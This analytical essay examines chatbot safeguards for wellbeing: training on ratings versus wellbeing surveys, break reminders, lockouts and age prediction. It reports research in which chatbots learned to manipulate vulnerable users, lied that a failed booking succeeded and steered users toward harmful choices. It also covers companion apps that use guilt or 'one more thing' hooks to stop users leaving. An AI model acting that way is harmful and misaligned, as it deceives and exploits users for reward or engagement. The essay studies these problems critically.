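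Because user ratings are pooled, a model trained on them learns from some vulnerable users how to treat others who resemble them. Paid annotators' ratings give it less opportunity to tailor its behavior this way, because it usually has no information about the annotator and can only learn what pleases annotators on average.

When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so these tests did not detect the change in its behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

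The study used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad advice. The experiments also optimised for user ratings alone, whereas OpenAI and Meta combine several signals. The study therefore does not show how often commercial chatbots behave like this or whether 2% is a realistic figure, but it does show that a company cannot rule out the problem by checking that most users get good replies.

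### One answer and hundreds of replies

Wellbeing surveys seem an obvious replacement for user approval as a training target because they ask about the outcome that matters. The main obstacle is working out which of the chatbot's replies improved or worsened a user's survey answer, which Anderson and colleagues call the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose a girl receives 200 replies from a chatbot in a week and then rates her week at six out of ten. Some of the replies helped with homework, some were jokes, and a few concerned a falling-out with a friend. She also slept badly and did well in an exam, which may have affected her rating. Giving all 200 replies the same reward would reinforce the useless ones along with the good ones. A survey about a single video avoids this problem because the rating applies only to that video.

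Some arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two randomly chosen groups, a survey needs roughly this many answers from each:

n = 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a change of 0.05, which is about the most that changing a feed's ranking usually achieves, requires 6,400 answers per group. If 200 replies contributed equally to that change, each would account for 0.00025, and detecting one reply's effect would require 256 million answers per group.

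The task is easier than this suggests, because similar replies recur and a company could study them together. It might compare a version of the chatbot that often offers reassurance with one that more often asks questions. But someone then has to decide beforehand which kinds of reply to compare, so the company can no longer rely on the survey alone to find the good replies.

Anderson and colleagues propose three ways of filling the gap, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view. The training algorithm can use this score as a reward immediately after each reply, but researchers would first have to check that the features predict better outcomes.

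A second option is to train a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. If the prediction rises from 5.0 to 5.2 after a reply, the reply gets a reward of 0.2. The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations and favour those after which people reported less regret or greater clarity. This avoids judging individual replies, but it requires many people to report back later. In each case the company trains on a substitute for wellbeing, and the failure of Meta's twelfth version shows what can happen when a chatbot is optimised too hard for a substitute.

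Late survey answers create another difficulty, because reward models go out of date. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 on the next batch of live chats, from October. It predicted annotators' choices 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. Users surveyed weeks after a conversation could easily be describing the effects of a chatbot that the company has already replaced.

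### Who would answer, and what they would give up

Feed surveys have low and uneven response rates, and a wellbeing survey for a chatbot would have the same problem. People who left because the chatbot upset them would not see a question inside the app, while those who had grown attached to it might be especially keen to answer.

The retirement of GPT-4o shows how strong that attachment can be. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was perhaps 100,000 people. Some objected that its successor had more guardrails against the kind of relationship they valued, and one wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. These users would probably have rated the model highly in a survey. They may have been right about what it did for them, but their answers alone would not be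 enough to tell comfort from dependence.

Privacy is a larger concern with chatbots than with social media feeds. To train on wellbeing answers, a company has to link each one to the conversations that came before it, which may include accounts of self-harm, family conflict or illness. An answer about whether a video was worth watching reveals far less. Anderson and colleagues accept that measuring wellbeing could encourage surveillance, and propose that companies collect as little data as possible, only from people who opt in. That would protect users better, but companies would get fewer answers, from a less representative group of users.

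### A chatbot that can influence the answer

A chatbot trained to raise survey scores could learn to write something warm just before the survey question appears, or to spend the week persuading the user that she is doing well. If such replies raised scores, training would make them more common, even if no one intended it.

In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking system failed. Users could not see the failure, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A survey a week later would probably catch this, because users would have discovered by then that they had no tickets.

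In the other setup, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience at first, so they rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks and push people towards the harmful choice. Its reward already depended partly on what happened after the advice, which made matters worse. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it shows that asking users later helps only if the harm has become clear to them by then. If a chatbot has gradually persuaded someone that her friends are not worth the trouble, she may sincerely report that her life has improved.

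No one knows whether a chatbot would learn to manipulate people over a whole week. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but the training was unstable, and they expect such behaviour to increase as methods improve. A company could lower the risk by asking its survey questions outside the chat, and by asking about sleep or time spent with friends as well as feelings. With both precautions, the chatbot could still change how a user sees her own life.

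### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said the company had changed how it used feedback after the sycophancy episode and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

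According to the same post, the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A return visit is no clearer a signal than a pause on a video. Someone may come back because the chatbot solved a problem, or because they find it hard to cope without it. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google criticise feed platforms for also treating retention as a sign of satisfaction.

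OpenAI doesn't mention training on wellbeing surveys in its August post or in either of its two accounts of the sycophancy episode, and Meta's paper doesn't include such a survey among its signals. Denton and colleagues write that evidence about long-term effects rarely informs developers' objectives, data or evaluations. I know of no developer that has disclosed training a chatbot on wellbeing surveys, though companies publish so little about their reward signals that one could be doing it privately.

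### The case for a wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues argue that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it. User approval would remain a reasonable training target for tasks such as coding and summarising.

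The strongest argument from advocates of training chatbots on wellbeing surveys is that training on user ratings already shapes people's lives, yet companies measure very little of the effect. Even poor evidence about wellbeing could therefore be more useful than excellent evidence about approval. These advocates also reject the idea that companies can leave training alone and fix everything through product design, because a chatbot trained to please will keep working against the features around it.

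Denton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but are more doubtful that the tools exist. They note that diaries and studies that follow people over time are hard to run at scale, and that their results are hard to trace to particular model behaviour because much else happens in people's lives. They call for new methods of turning such evidence into training objectives, and warn that standards of wellbeing differ between people and cultures.

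I find the case for changing the goal convincing, but both papers only argue for it. Neither reports training a chatbot in the way it recommends, or shows that a company could do so reliably. Letting users opt in answers part of the objection about paternalism, but it may miss the people who most need the mode. A lonely teenager who wants comfort has little reason to choose a coach who will challenge her. Making the mode compulsory for teenagers would reach her, but it would also remove the choice that Anderson and colleagues rely on to justify it.

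### Surveys as a test

Using a survey to evaluate a chatbot is much easier than using it for training. A company randomly assigns people to the old version or the new one, asks both groups the same questions several weeks later and compares the averages. It only needs to know which version each person used. It does not have to link survey answers to conversations or work out which of the chatbot's 200 replies to a user mattered.

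OpenAI also has enough users for such a survey. If only 0.6% of people respond, as in one online survey, getting 6,400 answers per group would mean inviting about 1.1 million people to each, or about 0.2% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, roughly one every ten weeks, which would leave time for a survey after a month. Researchers have also used randomised trials to study chatbots and wellbeing. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, links to one by the company and the MIT Media Lab.

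Anderson and colleagues suggest that companies use follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. Even then, I think a company should keep some wellbeing questions out of training. If it trains on every question it asks, it will be judging a model by the measure it taught the model to raise, as OpenAI was in April 2025.

As with ranking changes in feeds, an average could still miss harm to the people at greatest risk. Suppose a new version lowers the wellbeing of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The overall average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, and by the same formula a company would need 160,000 answers per group to detect the drop. If it surveyed only the affected users, it would need 64 per group. It would have to identify those users before the trial, for instance by asking everyone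 about loneliness and distress, and then make a particular effort to get their answers at the end.

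## Break reminders and time limits

A company can limit how long someone spends reading replies without knowing what makes a reply good. Break reminders and time limits also don't change a social media feed's ranking formula or a chatbot's trained model.

These tools have similar names but differ in who switches them on and in how hard it is to carry on once they appear:

| Design | What triggers it | What the user must do to continue | Example |
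|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissible reminder | A length of use chosen by the company | Close or skip the message | ChatGPT's break reminders |
| Opt-in limit | A length of use chosen by the user, who must first find the setting | Anything from closing a message to waiting until the next day | Meta's Take a Break |
| Default limit | A length of use chosen by the company and switched on in advance | Override the limit or change the setting | TikTok's daily limit |
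| Enforced lockout | A schedule or a daily maximum | Wait | ChatGPT's Quiet Hours |

Whether a tool is opt-in or on by default does not determine how strict it is. Meta's opt-in Take a Break feature only showed a reminder, even to people who had sought it out. TikTok's default limit for under-18s, announced in 2023, was 60 minutes a day, but teenagers could enter a passcode and keep watching.

### What TikTok and Meta measured

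Much of what outsiders know about break reminders and time limits in social media feeds comes from American lawsuits. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a paper from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compares internal documents released in those cases with what Meta and TikTok told European regulators. Two of the paper's figures are easy to misread.

According to messages that plaintiffs cite, TikTok's head of research and development would accept a drop of no more than 5% in time spent when the company built screen-time features for minors and excessive users. Product teams then had to check that new tools stayed within that limit. For a teenager at the 90th percentile of use, who spent about four hours a day on TikTok, a 5% cut would be about 12 minutes.

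A plaintiffs' expert reports that in TikTok's own randomised test, the tools changed minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Chapman and Steinberg give no baseline for that test. According to another TikTok document, users the company believed to be under 15 averaged 1.74 hours a day, or about 104 minutes. Ten minutes would be nearly 10% of that. The tools may therefore have reduced use by more than management wanted, though the two documents may not cover the same users or dates.

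The second figure comes from Meta, which predicted before launching Take a Break that 99% of teenagers would not use it. Only 0.4% switched it on. Meta also expected the tool to have no effect on overall time spent or revenue. The adoption figures don't show whether Take a Break helped those who used it.

On TikTok, the use of these tools depended heavily on the default setting. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77 to 91% of users had daily limit reminders, which were on by default. Only about 1.5% had screen-time breaks and 0.7 to 1.8% had sleep reminders, both of which users had to turn on themselves. At least a fifth of users in TikTok's research wanted more tools of this kind, so lack of interest doesn't fully explain the gap. One expert witness counted seven steps to change the settings.

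A reminder that users can dismiss can reach almost everyone and still have little effect. TikTok made videos that encouraged people to take a break, but an undated internal study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of them.

All of this evidence calls for some caution. Most of it comes from plaintiffs' filings and expert witnesses, who had reason to pick the most damaging documents. The companies say they have not yet had a full chance to respond, and some of the studies predate later versions of the tools.

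### A trial of self-imposed limits

Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), reported in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed a screen-time tracking app on their phones. Some participants could also use it to set a daily limit for each social-media app, which took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, that social-media app closed, and they usually could not override the block straight away.

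Limits were optional, and 89% of the people offered the feature set one. Average social-media use among everyone offered it, including those who set no limit, fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with a control group. The effect held steady for 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which suggests they valued a limit they could not easily break.

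The study's design may help explain why 89% of people used limits here when only 0.4% turned on Meta's reminder. The researchers' surveys walked participants through setting a limit that matched how much they wanted to use each app. In a 2026 policy paper, also called *Digital addiction*, the same researchers say that simply offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect. The participants had also volunteered for a study of their phone use.

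Limits reduced time spent much more than they improved wellbeing. Overall wellbeing rose by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers paid people in another group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. That group cut back by 56 minutes a day, and its wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people felt less distracted. Neither group showed a significant change in happiness, depression or anxiety, although the surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use.

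As with wellbeing surveys, people differ widely from the average. The researchers estimate that self-control problems add more than 100 minutes a day to the social-media use of 13% of participants, but less than 10 minutes for 22%. A time limit could help the first group far more than the second.

The results were similar for participants under 30, but the study included no one under 18. It also tested limits that people chose for themselves. A fifteen-year-old whose parent or app imposes a limit may not want to keep to it and may move to another app.

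### Which minutes count

OpenAI introduced break reminders for ChatGPT in August 2025. They appeared during long sessions, and users could dismiss them. Character.AI had already said in December 2024 that it would notify users after an hour-long session. Neither company appears to have published a holdout experiment showing how many people stopped chatting because of the messages.

In July 2026 OpenAI said that teenagers who spent extended time in ChatGPT would get more frequent reminders, but it did not define "extended". The following month, a CNN report carried in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* put the threshold at 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period.

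The outside test did not match that description. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers saw two break reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages, which the Institute equates to about an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts divided among different chats. The Institute concluded that the reminders appeared to track the length of a single chat rather than a teenager's total time in the app.

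That reading is plausible, but two reminders are little evidence. One appeared about 40% of the way through its chat and the other about 60%. If the chats lasted only slightly more than 90 minutes, both reminders came well before the reported trigger. OpenAI may also count active time differently from the testers, or may not have finished rolling out the feature. Still, a rule based on 90 minutes within three hours should have produced a reminder during three hours of continuous use.

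The unit that a company counts can decide who gets a reminder. Here is what would happen to three teenagers under three versions of a 90-minute rule:

| Pattern of use in one day | 90 minutes in one chat | 90 minutes within three hours | 90 minutes in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat of 100 minutes | Reminder | Reminder | Reminder |
| Five 35-minute chats in a row | None | Reminder | Reminder |
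| Four 45-minute visits, five hours apart | None | None | Reminder |

The first teenager uses ChatGPT the least but is the only one who gets a reminder under every rule. The third uses it for three hours a day but gets a reminder only if the company adds up use over the whole day.

A break reminder that times each chat separately can miss long use, because people routinely start a new chat when they change the subject. A girl might ask for help with chemistry, start another chat about a friend, and return to the first an hour later. The timer would count her evening as several short visits. Feeds have less of this problem because the videos run in one stream. Chatbot companies can easily fix it by counting time by account, since they already know which account each chat belongs to.

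Time spent with a chatbot is only a rough measure of risk, even when it is tracked accurately. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day, so a reminder triggered at 90 minutes would reach only unusually heavy users. Some of them will be doing something harmless, such as finishing an essay. Someone else could spend five minutes describing a plan to hurt herself and never see a reminder.

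### When the chatbot encourages the user to stay

A chatbot's own replies can also work against a break reminder. The Institute tested this indirectly, with 168 prompts about friendship, attachment and growing up. ChatGPT told the tester with worried friends, "You don't have to stop talking to me", both before and after the teen mode launched, although OpenAI wrote in its new rules for under-18s that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence. When asked "Can we talk all night?", ChatGPT agreed in both periods but added that sleep is important.

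When testers described risks from other people, such as an aggressive brother or harassment at a party, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult. It rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. The Institute did not report what happened when a tester answered a break reminder directly, so the conflict between the reminder and ChatGPT's reply is only an inference, though a reasonable one.

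Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with AI characters, can be much more insistent. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each app, and two of them judged whether each response was manipulative.

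On average, 37.4% of the replies that five companion apps gave to users' goodbyes were emotionally manipulative. Some of these replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some implied that the companion would suffer, and some hinted at something interesting that the user would miss. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

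The audit does not show whether companies intended these responses. They could come from deliberate instructions, from training on engagement, or from characters that users had written to be clingy. Flourish shows that a companion app can politely let people leave.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such responses keep people talking. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly assigned them to one of six replies. People who got a neutral goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. People whose chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one.

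The relative increase is large mainly because almost nobody stayed after a neutral goodbye, and an extra 82 seconds is not much time. But participants were paid, had used this chatbot only once, and could stay at most ten minutes longer. A teenager who has talked to the same character every night for months may find it harder to leave, although a second experiment found no difference between people who had chatted for five minutes and those who had chatted for fifteen.

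People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment, but a measure of time spent would count the extra conversation as engagement. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while the pushier replies made people angry enough to answer back. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely.

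Bad publicity may not solve the problem either, because a company watching for complaints could easily miss its most effective tactic. In another experiment, people who read the most possessive replies were more likely to say they would stop using the app. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, had no significant effect on whether they said they would stop.

When a break reminder works, the user says goodbye and the chatbot replies, which is the point in a conversation that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Companies should therefore test the reminder and the reply together. They could also tell the model when a reminder has appeared and instruct it to support the user's decision to stop.

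### Adding effort to each message

Another approach is to make the chatbot take more effort to use. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six ways of doing this with 24 adults. One version required a prompt of at least 20 words, another revealed its answer for only 15 seconds at a time, and a third replied only with questions. Each participant wrote short paragraphs with each of the six versions, with an ordinary chatbot, and without a chatbot.

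Every version made the task feel harder and take longer than the ordinary chatbot did. Participants also felt more strongly that the writing was their own. The effort sometimes went into thinking about the subject and sometimes into getting around the obstacle. One person met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers.

Adding friction did not always reduce conversation. When the chatbot could give only one sentence at a time, participants sent about six prompts per task, compared with two for the ordinary version. That design could backfire if the aim is to get someone to stop. But hiding the answers discouraged some participants, and one gave up on the answers and wrote the paragraph alone.

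Chen and Gero did not measure wellbeing, and they designed the obstacles to keep people thinking, not to make them leave. Their study therefore cannot show whether friction would help someone who talks to a chatbot compulsively. It does suggest that a company should check which actions the friction makes harder. For example, requiring a distressed teenager to write 20 words before she gets an answer could discourage her from asking for help.

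### Quiet Hours

Chen and Gero also considered long delays before each answer, but dropped them because they could feel punitive in the middle of a conversation. A lockout scheduled in advance partly avoids this problem because the user knows when it will start.

Teenagers, or parents with a linked account, can set Quiet Hours in ChatGPT, during which it is unavailable. The Institute confirmed that the app shut down on schedule and displayed a message saying that a parent had set Quiet Hours. It also found that a teenager could bypass the lock, and asked OpenAI to fix this.

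A night-time lockout has the clearest purpose of the time-based tools for both social media and chatbots. Chapman and Steinberg report that TikTok's internal studies found 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. A chatbot that will talk all night could keep a teenager awake just as a feed can. A lockout also doesn't depend on persuading teenagers to stop, so an inviting reply cannot undo it. But no published trial appears to have tested whether Quiet Hours improve teenagers' sleep or whether teenagers just move to another chatbot.

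Lockouts also carry a risk in chatbots that they don't have in feeds, because they can cut off a user who is halfway through telling the chatbot that she wants to die. A safe lockout would at least need to show a crisis line on the closing screen. The same applies to a daily maximum, such as the one Character.AI imposed on minors before it ended open-ended chat for them.

### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

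Some reminders tell users that they are talking to a machine, and some American states now require chatbot companies to show these. OpenAI's help pages say that reminders in ChatGPT for Teens may do this as well as suggest a break. Social media feeds have no real equivalent, because people don't usually mistake a feed for a person.

The case for reminders that a chatbot is an AI is strongest when a user is confused. A young child may believe that a character is a person, and someone losing touch with reality may believe that a chatbot has a secret message for them. A reminder could also correct a misleading reply. When the Institute's testers asked questions such as "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT for Teens answered in the role of a partner. It did not always identify itself as an AI unless testers asked.

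The argument against reminding users that they are talking to an AI is that many attached users already know this, and that people can become attached without believing the chatbot is human. De Freitas and colleagues told participants that they would be talking to an AI companion, but many still responded to its pleas by reassuring it, and one offered to come back later that evening. Some people who objected to the retirement of GPT-4o also knew it was a model, since they were asking a company to keep it available.

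People may learn to ignore repeated break reminders, as TikTok users skipped the app's break videos. A lonely person who has just disclosed something painful might also read one as a rejection. Both risks are plausible but unproven, as are the benefits. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to see these reminders over several weeks and then measured their dependence, loneliness or wellbeing.

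How a chatbot words its replies probably matters more than how often it shows a reminder. When testers asked ChatGPT what scared it, it described simulated fears in the first person and put a disclaimer at the beginning or end, so the same message contained both the reminder and the illusion that it has feelings. OpenAI already instructs the model not to suggest to under-18s that it has feelings, and following that instruction would remove much of what the reminder is supposed to correct.

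## Age prediction and age verification

Many of the protections that chatbot companies have added since 2025 apply only to accounts they believe belong to minors. These include more frequent break reminders and OpenAI's rule against suggesting that ChatGPT has feelings. If a fourteen-year-old registers as a nineteen-year-old and the company doesn't notice, she gets neither. OpenAI says it does not show ads to teenagers, but the Youth AI Safety Institute points out that a teenager with an adult account can receive them, and that personalised ads can draw on a user's chats.

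Companion apps have the same weakness. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, covers Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi between July and September 2025. All four relied on app-store ratings, users' own statements of their age, or both. Apple's age checks worked only if a parent had switched on parental controls. Character.AI already had an under-18 version with stricter filters and fewer characters, but eSafety concluded that weak age checks limited what such measures could achieve.

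Companies have two main ways to assess a user's age. Age prediction uses behaviour and account data to estimate whether someone is under 18. Age verification checks a person's age with a document, a face scan or a third-party service. Prediction requires no action from users, so a company can run it on every account. Verification gives stronger evidence but requires users to provide personal information, and companies often use it only for those who dispute a prediction.

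### From signals to the teen setting

A teenager who gives her real age is placed in the teen setting. For everyone else, the company collects signals to estimate their age, such as how old the account is, when it is active and what topics come up. No single signal is conclusive. An account that is inactive during school hours and asks about eighth-grade algebra may belong to a student or a teacher.

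A classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) combines the signals into a score, such as a 70% probability that the user is a minor. The company chooses a threshold and applies the teen setting to every account that scores above it. Adults given the teen setting by mistake can appeal by verifying their age.

Setting the threshold requires a judgement about which mistakes matter more. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI promised to use the under-18 setting whenever it lacked confidence about a user's age or had incomplete information. That implies a low threshold, but OpenAI has not said how low.

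### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a chatbot has one million users and 10% of them are minors. Its classifier catches 88% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. (I invented these numbers for illustration, although the 88% matches a figure reported for ChatGPT.)

The classifier correctly flags 88,000 of the 100,000 minors and misses 12,000. It also wrongly flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. That puts 133,000 people in the teen setting, about 34% of whom are adults. The share is this high, even though the classifier is wrong about only one adult in twenty, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

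The other two rows below show what might happen if the company raised or lowered the threshold, again with invented numbers:

| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 89% |
| Middle | 88,000 | 12,000 | 45,000 | 66% |
| Low | 95,000 | 5,000 | 108,000 | 47% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 18,000 more minors and flags 36,000 more adults, or two adults for each extra minor. Lowering it again, from middle to low, flags nine more adults for each extra minor, because the minors still undetected are those who look most like adults.

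Wrongly flagging nine adults may be acceptable if they only lose some violent role-play and can get it back with a selfie. It is harder to defend if they lose the whole service. Complaints are also a poor guide to where the threshold should be, because adults placed in the teen setting have a reason to object, while a fourteen-year-old with an adult account has good reason not to. A company that adjusts its classifier in response to complaints will therefore tend to miss more minors.

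The example also understates how hard it is to identify minors, since many teenagers give their real age and need no prediction. Suppose 70,000 of the 100,000 minors do so. The classifier then has to find the other 30,000 among 930,000 accounts. At the same error rates, it catches 26,400 of them and still flags 45,000 adults, so only 37% of the people it flags are minors. Teenagers who lied about their age may take more care to seem older, which would lower the catch rate.

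### ChatGPT's system and its reported errors

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow within weeks. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) listed four signals: how long an account has existed, when it is active, how its use changes over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics people talk about.

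Predictions can change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may move to ChatGPT for Teens. The user then receives an email and a prompt to verify their age, but can keep using the teen version without verifying. Persona, an outside company, handles verification and asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Users can see their age category in their account settings.

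OpenAI gave no error rate when it launched the system. The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Journal reported that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. Sherwood News gives the same figure but also took it from the Journal, so it is not independent confirmation.

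The Decoder reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If the 12% error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would be in the adult version. That is a big assumption, because the published accounts don't make clear whether the rate covers teenagers who gave their real age, and OpenAI may have improved the classifier since.

Neither account gives the rate at which the system misclassifies adults as minors. The 12% means little without that rate, because a classifier could catch every minor by flagging everyone. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version and resented having to prove their age. Their complaints show that the error happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

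The 12% figure emerged because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic chats. The company postponed it indefinitely in early March, citing other priorities, though internal concerns and technical problems also contributed. A company can use different standards of proof for different features. An age estimate may be good enough to decide who gets a break reminder, where a mistake does little harm, but far too weak to decide who gets erotica. For erotica, the company could require everyone to verify their age.

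### Thirteen-year-olds with adult accounts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether ChatGPT would move a child out of the adult version. Its testers behaved like young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They brought up puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework, and needing a parent's permission or a lift.

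None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, and in some cases repeated it correctly, but it did not add visible safeguards or ask for verification.

This would be unlikely if the system caught 88% of minors like these. If each account had an independent 88% chance of detection, the system would miss all three of a group of three only about 0.2% of the time. But the Institute doesn't say how many accounts "several" means, and the results were not independent, because the testers used the same approach on every account.

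The test accounts were also unusual, because a thousand prompts in a week is heavy use even when divided among several accounts. A real teenager with a year of history would give the classifier far more data. The system may need longer than a week, or it may rely heavily on stated age when an account is new. The test also included no real adults, so it provides no evidence about how often adults are wrongly flagged as minors. Its results can't be used to estimate an error rate for ChatGPT's users as a whole.

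It shows that a child can tell ChatGPT her age and keep the adult version for at least several days. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer setting when it has incomplete information, since a week-old history and a contradiction about the user's age seem to count as incomplete information.

This is probably because stating an age to the chatbot, like disclosing distress, doesn't by itself change the account's settings, which depend on a separate age classifier. OpenAI has some reason not to switch an account over one sentence, because an adult might be writing a story or typing a question for a child. But repeated statements alongside a week of middle-school homework are much stronger evidence. The company could at least respond by asking the user to verify their age, which would be only a small inconvenience for an adult.

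The Institute worries that parents will see ChatGPT adapt its answers for a 13-year-old and assume that the teen protections are on. The age category in the account settings is a better guide to whether they are. The Institute also wants OpenAI to say which accounts are subject to prediction and how quickly the protections should start.

A chatbot's acknowledgement of a user's age may also matter legally. Colorado's privacy law requires companies to obtain specific consent for certain activities when they know that a user is a minor or "willfully disregard" that fact. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025) explains that the phrase has no universally accepted definition. This leaves open whether a company willfully disregards a user's age when its chatbot repeats that age back to her, a question that did not arise in this form with social-media feeds.

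### Character.AI's use of characters as a signal

When Character.AI announced its age checks in October 2025, it planned to estimate users' ages partly from the type of character they chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. ChatGPT mostly lacks this signal. Ars Technica's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that the company would also use conversations, other activity on the platform and information from connected social-media accounts.

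Choosing a chatbot character is much like following an account on social media. The choice reveals less about the user than the conversation does, but it is also a weaker clue to age, because many adults enjoy school stories and fantasy heroes.

According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Character.AI users whose account data suggest they are adults don't have to do anything. Users flagged as minors can dispute this by taking a selfie, and Persona asks for an ID only if the selfie check fails. In November 2025 these checks ran only in the United States, and users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported seeing no prompts. Some adults said the system had wrongly flagged them and given them no way to submit an ID. Character.AI told them to contact support.

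Both kinds of mistake have worse consequences on Character.AI than in ChatGPT, which makes the lack of published error rates a more serious problem. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses open-ended chat altogether until she proves her age, and a missed minor keeps a feature that Character.AI decided was unsuitable for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that Megan Garcia, who sued the company after her son died by suicide, called its age verification "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work. Even a perfect age check would not protect adults, and Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, said in the same article that some of them are vulnerable to these chatbots too.

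### What carries over from social media

Age verification works much the same way for a chatbot as for a feed, because it checks the person rather than what she does in the product. Chatbot and social-media companies also share suppliers. Roblox, Reddit and Substack use Persona, according to Biometric Update. JanitorAI, a companion chatbot, uses k-ID, which also serves Discord, Twitch and Snapchat, and someone who has verified her age on Discord or Snapchat can reuse the result on JanitorAI.

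The ways teenagers get around age checks on social media also work on chatbots. A teenager can ask an older brother to take the selfie, or use a VPN to appear to be in another country. Before Chub AI withdrew from Australia, the company itself told users there to try a VPN when they searched for certain restricted companions.

Age prediction transfers less neatly from social networks to chatbots. Instagram also uses a classifier to look for teenagers who registered as adults, and Biometric Update compares ChatGPT's system to YouTube's. But a social network has data on who a user's friends are, and teenagers are mostly friends with other teenagers. A chatbot usually lacks this data and relies instead on what the user writes, which may be better or worse evidence of age. Without comparable error rates for Instagram and ChatGPT, nobody outside the companies can tell which system works better.

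Australia offers the largest test of age checks on social media. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. To measure how accurate the checks are, researchers would need to know how many under-16s still have accounts and how many older users lost theirs, as well as how many accounts the platforms removed. The platforms have to tell 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, so the results would not transfer directly to a chatbot with an age threshold of 18.

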